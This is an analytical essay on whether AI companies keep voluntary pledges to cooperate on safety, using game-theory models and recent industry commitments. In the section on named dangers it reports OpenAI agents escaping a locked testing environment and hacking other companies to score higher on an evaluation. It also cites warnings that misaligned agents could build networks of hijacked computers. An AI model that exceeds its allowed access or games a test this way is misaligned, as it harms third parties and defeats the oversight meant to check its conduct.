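# Whether AI developers and deployers keep their promises to cooperate against a shared risk

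## Which AI actors have promised to cooperate, and against what

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose research arm is Google DeepMind. Their competitors include Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI, and younger firms in Europe, Canada and Asia. Since 2023 these rivals have repeatedly promised in public to help contain dangers that none of them could contain alone. Nearly all of these promises are voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that voluntary frameworks have been a common approach to US federal AI policy under two presidents. That approach depends heavily on whether the companies keep their word.

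A declared commitment, or pledge, is a public statement by an AI company, a deployer or a government that it will act, or refrain from acting, to reduce a risk it shares with others. A deployer is a firm that uses an AI system, often one built by another company, in its own products or operations. A risk is shared when the harm would fall on all the partners and each partner's conduct can make it more or less likely. If one careless company's model helps somebody release a pathogen, the staff and customers of more careful companies are as exposed as its own.

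### Four kinds of declaration

The declarations differ in what the signatories owe, and to whom, and so in what would count as a breach.

In a joint statement of concern, people or companies declare that a danger exists and that somebody should act on it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement drafted by the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME described the statement as the most unified one the industry's leaders had yet made on the subject. The signatories did not commit to any action, so the statement contains no promise they could break.

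Much the same is true of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, and a day later Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported over 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They wanted mechanisms ready for later use and did not call for a slowdown now, as the commentator thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Any duty would fall on the government. Both statements come close to what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that requires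 no sacrifice and binds nobody, although a chief executive who has signed a warning of extinction will find it harder to plead ignorance afterwards.

Parallel promises to a government weigh more, at least on paper. Each company gives the same undertaking to the same authority, and none of them owes anything to its rivals. The first large example dates from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, which a policy archive preserves as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), has eight undertakings:

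- to test systems for security before release, partly with independent experts;
- to share information on managing risks with each other and with governments, civil society and academia;
- to guard unreleased model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model;
- to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated content;
- to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do;
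- to give priority to research on societal risks such as bias;
- to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On the day the first commitments were announced, the Associated Press pointed out that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, in a report PBS carried as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the companies' public conduct with their promises and found an average score of 52%.

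The promises that 16 companies made to the British and South Korean governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 go further. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publishing, before the next summit in France, a safety framework that sets the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. If a company cannot bring a risk below its threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No other promise from 2023 or 2024 could require a company to give up as much. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. A company could therefore keep its promise by raising a threshold. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined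 by February 2025.

The most recent promise of this kind is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is the president's preferred name for AI in general. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. Because each company that signs such a document answers to the government, one company's breach does not release the others from the promise. The weakness is that the government may lose interest or be replaced. The administration that collected the 2023 promises left office in January 2025.

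Agreements between companies are much rarer. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded on 26 July 2023, five days after their visit to the White House. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, lists four aims: to advance safety research, to identify good practice, to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and companies, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. For the first year, the founders planned a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks, and "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about risks between companies and governments, modelled on how security researchers disclose software flaws.

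Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, demonstrate a strong commitment to their safety and are willing to take part in joint work. The founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which limited membership to the leading developers and those about to overtake them. They did not settle who would judge a member's commitment or what would happen to a member that fell short; a charter, an advisory board and a governance structure were to follow. Confino (2023), who covered the launch for Fortune, quoted an observer who said that policymakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence over the rules. More important for cooperation, no founder promised to forgo anything, so a member can release any model at any time without breaking a commitment made in the announcement.

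Competition law probably explains part of the shortage. Rivals who agree to hold back a product look like a cartel to a court. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, has conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The Accord is partly an agreement between companies, because its signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI.

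A company can get around that difficulty by promising, on its own and in public, to match what a rival has promised. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up, a policy now called pacing. His first step was to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly treats as support without a policy. A promise to match leaves open whether the follower means to copy the leader's words or its conduct. If the leader lets its evaluators see little, the follower can do the same and claim to have kept its promise.

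Governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, as parties and not only as recipients of promises, so it does not fit neatly into any of these categories. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), six governments, ten companies and four civil-society signatories commit to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The companies also agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, which added that it was not yet clear how the commitments would be enforced. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a similar complaint from the French safety group CeSIA, that the Call lacks effective means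 of enforcement.

On 3 December 2026 the six signatories of the Accord met members of the administration's AI task force and set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists those dates. The table gives the main declarations in order.

| Date | Declaration | Kind | Who promised what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | Joint concern | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with hundreds of others, called the risk a global priority | TIME |
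| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Promise to a government | Seven companies promised testing, security and public reporting | AGORA |
| 26 July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Agreement between companies | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised joint research and shared information | Google |
| 12 September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | Promise to a government | Eight more companies made voluntary commitments on AI risks | White House |
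| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Promise to governments | Sixteen companies promised to set risk thresholds and to stop if they could not stay below them | AGORA |
| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Joint concern | Over 1,200 employees asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down | Nolan |
| September 2026 | Altman's reply to Amodei | Promise to match | OpenAI promised to admit evaluators with employee-level access | Outlook India |
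| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Promise to a government | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised controls, audits and board oversight | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Mixed | Governments, companies and civil-society signatories promised common evaluation and risk management | Prime Minister of Canada |
| 3 December 2026 | Dates for the Accord | Promise to a government | The six signatories accepted target dates of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | CNA |

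Only OpenAI and Anthropic joined all five of the main undertakings: the White House commitments of 2023, the Forum, the Seoul commitments, the Accord and the Paris Call. Microsoft is missing from the Accord, and Google and Meta are missing from the Paris Call. The larger gap is in Chinese participation. Zhipu.ai signed at Seoul, which the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlighted, but no Chinese company signed the Accord or appears on the first list for Paris. BetaKit notes that neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris Call. Few deployers have joined either. The Accord's wording covers those "training and deploying" frontier models, and Crowell & Moring observe that few companies train such models but many deploy them. It is not yet clear whether deployers will adopt the Accord's terms.

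### The dangers they name

In July 2023 the White House and the seven companies named biosecurity and cybersecurity risks, along with bias, invasion of privacy, and fraud using AI-generated content. The founders of the Forum named no particular catastrophe. The Seoul signatories wrote of "severe risks" and left each company to specify them, and people who welcomed the text had different risks in mind. In the UK government's release, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, counted misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed a commitment to halt models that present extreme risks.

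By the autumn of 2026, the behavior of AI systems themselves had become a leading concern. The Accord covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, as well as models that hack or gain unintended access to other systems. The Paris signatories named misuse in the cyber domain and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A model is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers did not intend. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei's essay adds serious economic disruption to the list of risks, and he warned that within six to twelve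 months sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The 2023 sentence that mentions extinction obliges nobody, and loss of control did not appear in a declaration with duties attached until 2026. Perhaps companies name the worst dangers most freely when doing so commits them to nothing. It is just as possible that a danger has to become concrete before anyone can write a duty about it, and the dates fit both explanations.

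Some items on these lists are barely shared risks. A company that fails to mark its AI-generated images harms the people they deceive, but does little harm to rivals that mark theirs. The risk is shared when a company's agents escape onto the internet or its model helps to make a weapon, because this endangers its rivals along with everyone else. In such cases, each company's interest depends on what the others do.

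### A game with two labs

A small numerical game shows that dependence exactly. Suppose two labs have each pledged to hold back any model that fails a safety test, and each must now keep or break the pledge without knowing what the other will do. Each lab earns 5 from the market if both keep the pledge or both break it, because neither gains a lead. If only one breaks it, that lab earns 8 and the other earns 2. The chance of disaster is 2% if neither breaks the pledge, 17% if one does and 22% if both do. In a disaster each lab loses L, in the same units as its earnings, so L = 20 means a loss four times what a lab earns when the two split the market evenly. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

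A lab's expected payoff is its market earnings minus the chance of disaster times L:

| | The other lab keeps | The other lab breaks |
|---|---|---|
| This lab keeps | 5 − 0.02L | 2 − 0.17L |
| This lab breaks | 8 − 0.17L | 5 − 0.22L |

Suppose first that the other lab keeps. Breaking brings in 3 more from the market and adds 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Keeping is therefore better when 0.15L is greater than 3, which means when L is above 20. Now suppose that the other lab breaks. Breaking as well still brings in 3 more, but it adds only 5 points to a danger that is already high, so keeping is better only when 0.05L is greater than 3, which means when L is above 60. Three cases follow, and one value of L from each shows how they differ:

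| L | Both keep | Lone breaker | Lone keeper | Both break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 4.2 | 1.2 | −4.8 | −3.8 |
| 80 | 3.4 | −5.6 | −11.6 | −12.6 |

Below L = 20, each lab does better by breaking its promise, whatever the other lab does. At L = 10, a lab that breaks its promise gets 6.3 instead of 4.8 if the other keeps its promise, and 2.8 instead of 0.3 if the other breaks it. Both labs therefore break their promises and get 2.8 each, though both would have got 4.8 by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising doesn't change the outcome, because even a lab that fully trusts the other's promise gains by breaking its own.

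When L is between 20 and 60, each lab prefers to keep its promise if, and only if, it expects the other to do the same. At L = 40, if the other lab keeps its promise, keeping yields 4.2 and breaking yields 1.2. If the other lab breaks its promise, keeping yields −4.8 and breaking yields −3.8. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, and it can settle with both labs keeping or both breaking, depending on what each expects the other to do. A lab that puts the probability of the other keeping at p should keep when p is greater than 30/L − 0.5. It needs to be more than 70% sure of the other at L = 25, but only more than 25% sure at L = 40. In this range, anything that makes a promise more believable can change the outcome.

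Above 60 each lab does better by keeping whatever the other does, and a pledge is hardly necessary.

Axios calls the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer slowing down together, while any lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in the assurance game, where at L = 40 joint restraint is best and lone restraint is worst. The two games differ in what a lab would do if it were certain that its rivals were holding back. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged that slowing down alone was too risky for any lab, but this does not show which game the labs are in.

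The middle case exists only because the first breach adds more danger than the second. That assumption seems reasonable for a catastrophe that a single reckless lab could cause. If each breach added the same 15 points, both thresholds would be 20 and the assurance game would disappear. If the second breach added more than the first, there would be a range of L in which each lab would want to break its promise only if the other kept its own.

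The game is simpler than the companies' real situation in several ways, some of which make cooperation look easier than it is and others harder. It has two players and one round, whereas real labs meet again and can punish a breach later, though there are also more of them to watch. In the game, both labs agree on L and on the odds, but real labs may not, and each will act on the loss it believes it faces. L also covers only what a lab itself would lose, so a disaster could ruin millions of people and still leave L below 20 for a company that counts only its own financial losses. The game has no government to impose a fine and no inspector to find a hidden breach. Each lab in the game either keeps its promise or breaks it, while a company that signed at Seoul can revise its own threshold, publish its reasons and carry on.

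## The case that pledges fail once they become costly

Sceptics about voluntary pledges expect companies to break them as soon as keeping them becomes costly. A promise doesn't change the payoffs in the two-lab game, so the sceptics expect this even of companies that promise in good faith. On this view, a company acts according to its market position and its own exposure to the danger, and its pledges at most describe what it would do anyway. Amodei concedes part of the point. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

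### A race in which each team chooses its own safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument formally. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses only its level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

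A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. The e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Capabilities range up to a maximum µ, and the higher µ is, the more skill counts compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score in the race, which seldom decides the winner when µ is 10 but often does when µ is 2.

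The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), and teams cut safety to that level. If µ is at least en, they don't cut safety at all.

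Under that formula, more teams (a higher n) mean more danger. A team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, and in a crowded race it rarely expects to win. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose s = 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster.

Knowledge makes things worse in a different way. A team that knows only its own capability has a reason to cut corners if it is weak, since it can hardly win otherwise. When all capabilities are public, what matters is the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s by going just below s − Δ. It will do so as long as s − Δ is worth more to it than the s(1 − e) it gets from letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to Δ/e before the runner-up gives up. With e = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the leader wins with a system that has a 70%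 chance of causing a disaster. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everybody's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

The pattern has exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to come first.

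The model contains no promises, but suppose we add one: no team knows the others' capabilities, and all of them pledge complete safety. A team that then cuts safety by ε gains εe/µ and loses ε/n, so it breaks the pledge whenever µ is less than en. When µ is at least en, the pledge holds, but the teams would have chosen complete safety without it.

This bleak result depends on several assumptions: the first team to finish takes the whole prize, there is only one race, nobody can detect or punish a team that cuts corners, and safety brings a team no commercial benefit. Amodei (2026) disputes the last of these in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes recruits who told rivals they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, after which the rivals became interested in that practice. The value of e matters most. The race is very dangerous when teams fear losing to each other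 about as much as they fear a disaster. If a team thinks a disaster is ten times as bad as losing to a rival, e is 0.1, and the figure for five teams with full knowledge falls from 67.2% to 11.7%.

The finding about knowledge is also narrow, because it concerns knowing how capable rivals are, not whether they keep their safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues, to help establish a common yardstick. In the race model, such a yardstick makes a close race more dangerous. However, outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and OpenAI wants the measure to serve as a basis for common limits, which the race model leaves out.

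### What a promise tells the other lab

In the assurance game both labs want to keep if they trust each other, so one might expect talk to be enough. Robert Aumann, a game theorist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that it is not. His example is a game for two players, who talk first and then choose separately. The table gives one player's payoff:

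| | The other cooperates | The other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9 | 0 |
| Play safe | 8 | 7 |

Both players do best if they cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Each therefore needs to be more than 87.5% sure that the other will cooperate for it to be worth the risk. A player who promises to cooperate wants to be believed whether or not he means it. If he means it, being believed gets him 9 instead of 0, and if he intends to play safe, it gets him 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of player make the same promise, so hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of what he will do.

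The two-lab game has the same feature. A lab that intends to break its pledge gets 3 + 0.05L more if its rival keeps its own pledge than if the rival breaks it, and that difference is positive for any loss L. At L = 25, the lab gets 3.75 if its rival keeps and −0.5 if its rival breaks, so it has good reason to sign a joint statement, praise the rival's restraint and promise its own. Both labs would be better off if both kept their pledges, but at this L a lab does better by keeping only if it is more than 70% sure that its rival will keep too. A lab that is less sure will break, and its rival's promise doesn't make it any surer, because a rival that intended to break would promise the same thing.

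Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's survey *Cheap Talk* (1996) distinguishes self-committing promises from self-signalling ones. A promise is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, wants to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the promise is true. A lab's promise to keep is self-committing but not self-signalling between L = 20 and L = 60, and it is neither below 20.

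The argument assumes that a lab can break its word without penalty. If doing so loses it staff, customers or a lawsuit, the 3.75 shrinks, and a promise becomes some evidence that the lab intends to keep it. Aumann's point is that a promise without such penalties has neither effect.

### Why high compliance may mean little

Governments keep most of their treaties, and defenders of voluntary agreements can point to this. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, replies to scholars who had observed that states generally comply and that breaches mostly come from unclear texts or lack of means, and who had concluded that penalties are of little use. It argues that states choose which agreements to make. A government that expects to be tempted to break a demanding treaty, and knows that nobody will punish breaches,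 will prefer to sign an undemanding one and comply with it. Compliance would then be high without penalties, even if any treaty that asked for more needed them.

They called the missing quantity depth, meaning how much an agreement changes what its parties would otherwise have done. The deeper the agreement, the more a party gains by breaking it, and the stronger the enforcement it needs.

AI pledges vary widely in how much they require a company to change. Promising to publish what a system can do requires little of a company that already issues such reports, but a company that keeps the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all could lose its place in the market. A compliance score that counts both promises equally will be higher the more easy promises it includes.

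In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Shortly before a California law began requiring large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, the company wrote a separate document to comply with it, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher says this document is much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy and sets out tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

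But sceptics can make this argument untestable by counting every broken pledge as proof that pledges fail and every kept one as proof that it was shallow. They need to measure a pledge's depth separately, by asking what the company would have done without it. Some evidence of this kind counts against the sceptics. When Anthropic (2026) revised its voluntary policy, it reported that earlier versions had led it to develop classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, to meet its own standard for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If that is right, the pledge had some depth and Anthropic kept that part of it. But the company is judging its own record, and it says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost.

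### Promises that depend on rivals

That voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best test so far of a deep pledge. Anthropic first published it in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety work falls behind.

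Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

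| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
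| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

No row covers the situation in the race model, where a careless rival is close behind, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of the competition and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not require it to. The promise to delay only while ahead closely resembles the equilibrium in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead.

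Anthropic's main reason is the collective problem that the sceptics describe. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic adds that tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that it might be impossible for any company to provide the highest safeguards alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

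The policy acknowledges that the feared situation, a pause while rivals race on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up its promise because of a disadvantage it expected but had not yet suffered. For a sceptic, this is stronger evidence that pledges don't bind than a breach under pressure would be, since the prospect alone was enough. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

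The defence of Anthropic is that it changed the policy's wording openly instead of keeping the wording and bending its meaning. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But his account shows how a pledge that becomes hard to keep can fail without anyone announcing it, because the company that made the pledge also decides when it applies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the change to TIME by saying that one-sided commitments made no sense while rivals were "blazing ahead".

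OpenAI had written a provision of this kind ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first rigorously confirm the release, and it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unguarded system raises the danger for everyone, so OpenAI's own safeguards can then prevent less of it.

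Critics read the clause as an invitation to weaken safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected several responses in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, replied that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, concluded that competitive pressure, not safety, drives its decisions. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting it.

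Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under the two companies' clauses. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has been careless, so it must keep them in place while it is unsure. Anthropic must match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, so it has no duty to delay without that evidence. Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. OpenAI's clause, which drew the complaints about a race to the bottom, is therefore more demanding on paper, although OpenAI alone judges whether its conditions are met.

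Parties that intend to keep an agreement may still want an escape clause. In a study of trade treaties, *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that governments facing uncertain pressure at home will accept deeper agreements if they can suspend them temporarily, provided that doing so carries some penalty. A lab in the assurance game has good reason to want such an exit, because it does not want to be the only one keeping its pledge. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would write the same clause, so outsiders cannot tell from the clause which kind of lab wrote it. Public acknowledgement and a board vote are modest deterrents to using an exit that could give a lab a lead in the market.

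The companies' conduct in the autumn of 2026 fits the sceptical position less well. In February, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By November, two companies were slowing down without that help. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI maintains the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release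 of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

A theory in which competition always wins did not predict these costly acts, but they don't show that pledges work either. OpenAI paused after its own agents broke into other companies' systems, which probably raised the loss it expected to bear itself. In the two-lab game, a lab whose L has risen far enough holds back with or without a promise. Anthropic had dropped its duty to pause nine months before it paused. In both cases, the danger the company perceived explains its restraint at least as well as any earlier promise.

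### Experiments in which talk works

The best reply to Aumann comes from a laboratory experiment with people. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Gary Charness tested the conjecture by having pairs play for money in a game built like Aumann's. In one version, one player sent the other a non-binding message about what he intended to do, and then both chose. Most pairs reached the cooperative outcome, far more than when nobody could send a message. When the sender instead chose privately before writing the message, much of the benefit disappeared. By Aumann's reasoning, the order should make no difference, since a sender wants to be believed either way. The players apparently trusted a statement of intention more than a report on a choice already made.

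Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton also found in their experiments for *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001) that messages moved play towards cooperation, but the incentive to mislead reduced how much they helped. Agreements were more fragile in a game with Aumann's structure, which has this incentive, than in one where a player who plays safe does not care what the other does.

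Communication increases cooperation even in dilemmas where each person gains by breaking a promise, whatever the others do. In the meta-analysis *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), Daniel Balliet combined 45 effect sizes and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations (d = 1.01). This means the average participant who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84% of those who could not. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46), and it was stronger in larger groups. A strict reading of the prisoner's dilemma predicts no effect, so the theory leaves out something about how people respond to promises.

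Whether firms respond in the same way is less certain. Most participants in such experiments decide individually, over small sums, and separate within hours, while companies decide through boards and committees with billions of dollars at stake. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared groups with individuals and found that groups generally competed harder in the same kind of dilemma.

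In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg let some pairs of players exchange promises, then secretly gave some players a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else. Players tended to keep their own promises, but another person's promise to the new partner had little effect on them. A chief executive or new administration that inherits a predecessor's pledge is in much the same position.

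The form of communication also matters. A pledge in a press release is closer to Balliet's written messages, which had less than half the effect of discussion in person. The regular meetings that the White House Accord provides for would be closer to discussion in person, if competition law allows them. That law is some evidence that talk between firms can work. Authorities prosecute executives for fixing prices because cartels often last for years, even though courts will not enforce the agreements and each member gains by undercutting the others. However, cartel members deal with each other repeatedly and usually have some way of finding out who has cheated.

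## The case that a common danger can hold rivals together

AI developers might hold back because they all fear the same disaster, much as cartel members hold their prices because they all want the same profit. On this view, if the fear is strong enough, a pledge needs no court or inspector to enforce it, because each company would rather keep its word than face what happens when everyone breaks theirs. Even the sceptics' reading of the 2026 pauses supports this view. If perceived danger made OpenAI and Anthropic stop, more of it might make their rivals stop too.

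### How fear lowers the trust a lab needs

The two-lab game makes the claim exact, because the confidence a lab needs in its rival, 30/L − 0.5, falls as L rises. That threshold comes from comparing average payoffs. If the rival keeps its pledge with probability q, keeping is worth q(5 − 0.02L) + (1 − q)(2 − 0.17L), and breaking is worth q(8 − 0.17L) + (1 − q)(5 − 0.22L). The advantage of keeping over breaking is the difference between them:

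0.05L + 0.10Lq − 3

Keeping is at least as good as breaking when

q ≥ (3 − 0.05L) / (0.10L)

| L | Confidence needed in a single rival | Confidence needed in each of four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70% | 91% |
| 30 | 50% | 84% |
| 40 | 25% | 71% |
| 50 | 10% | 56% |

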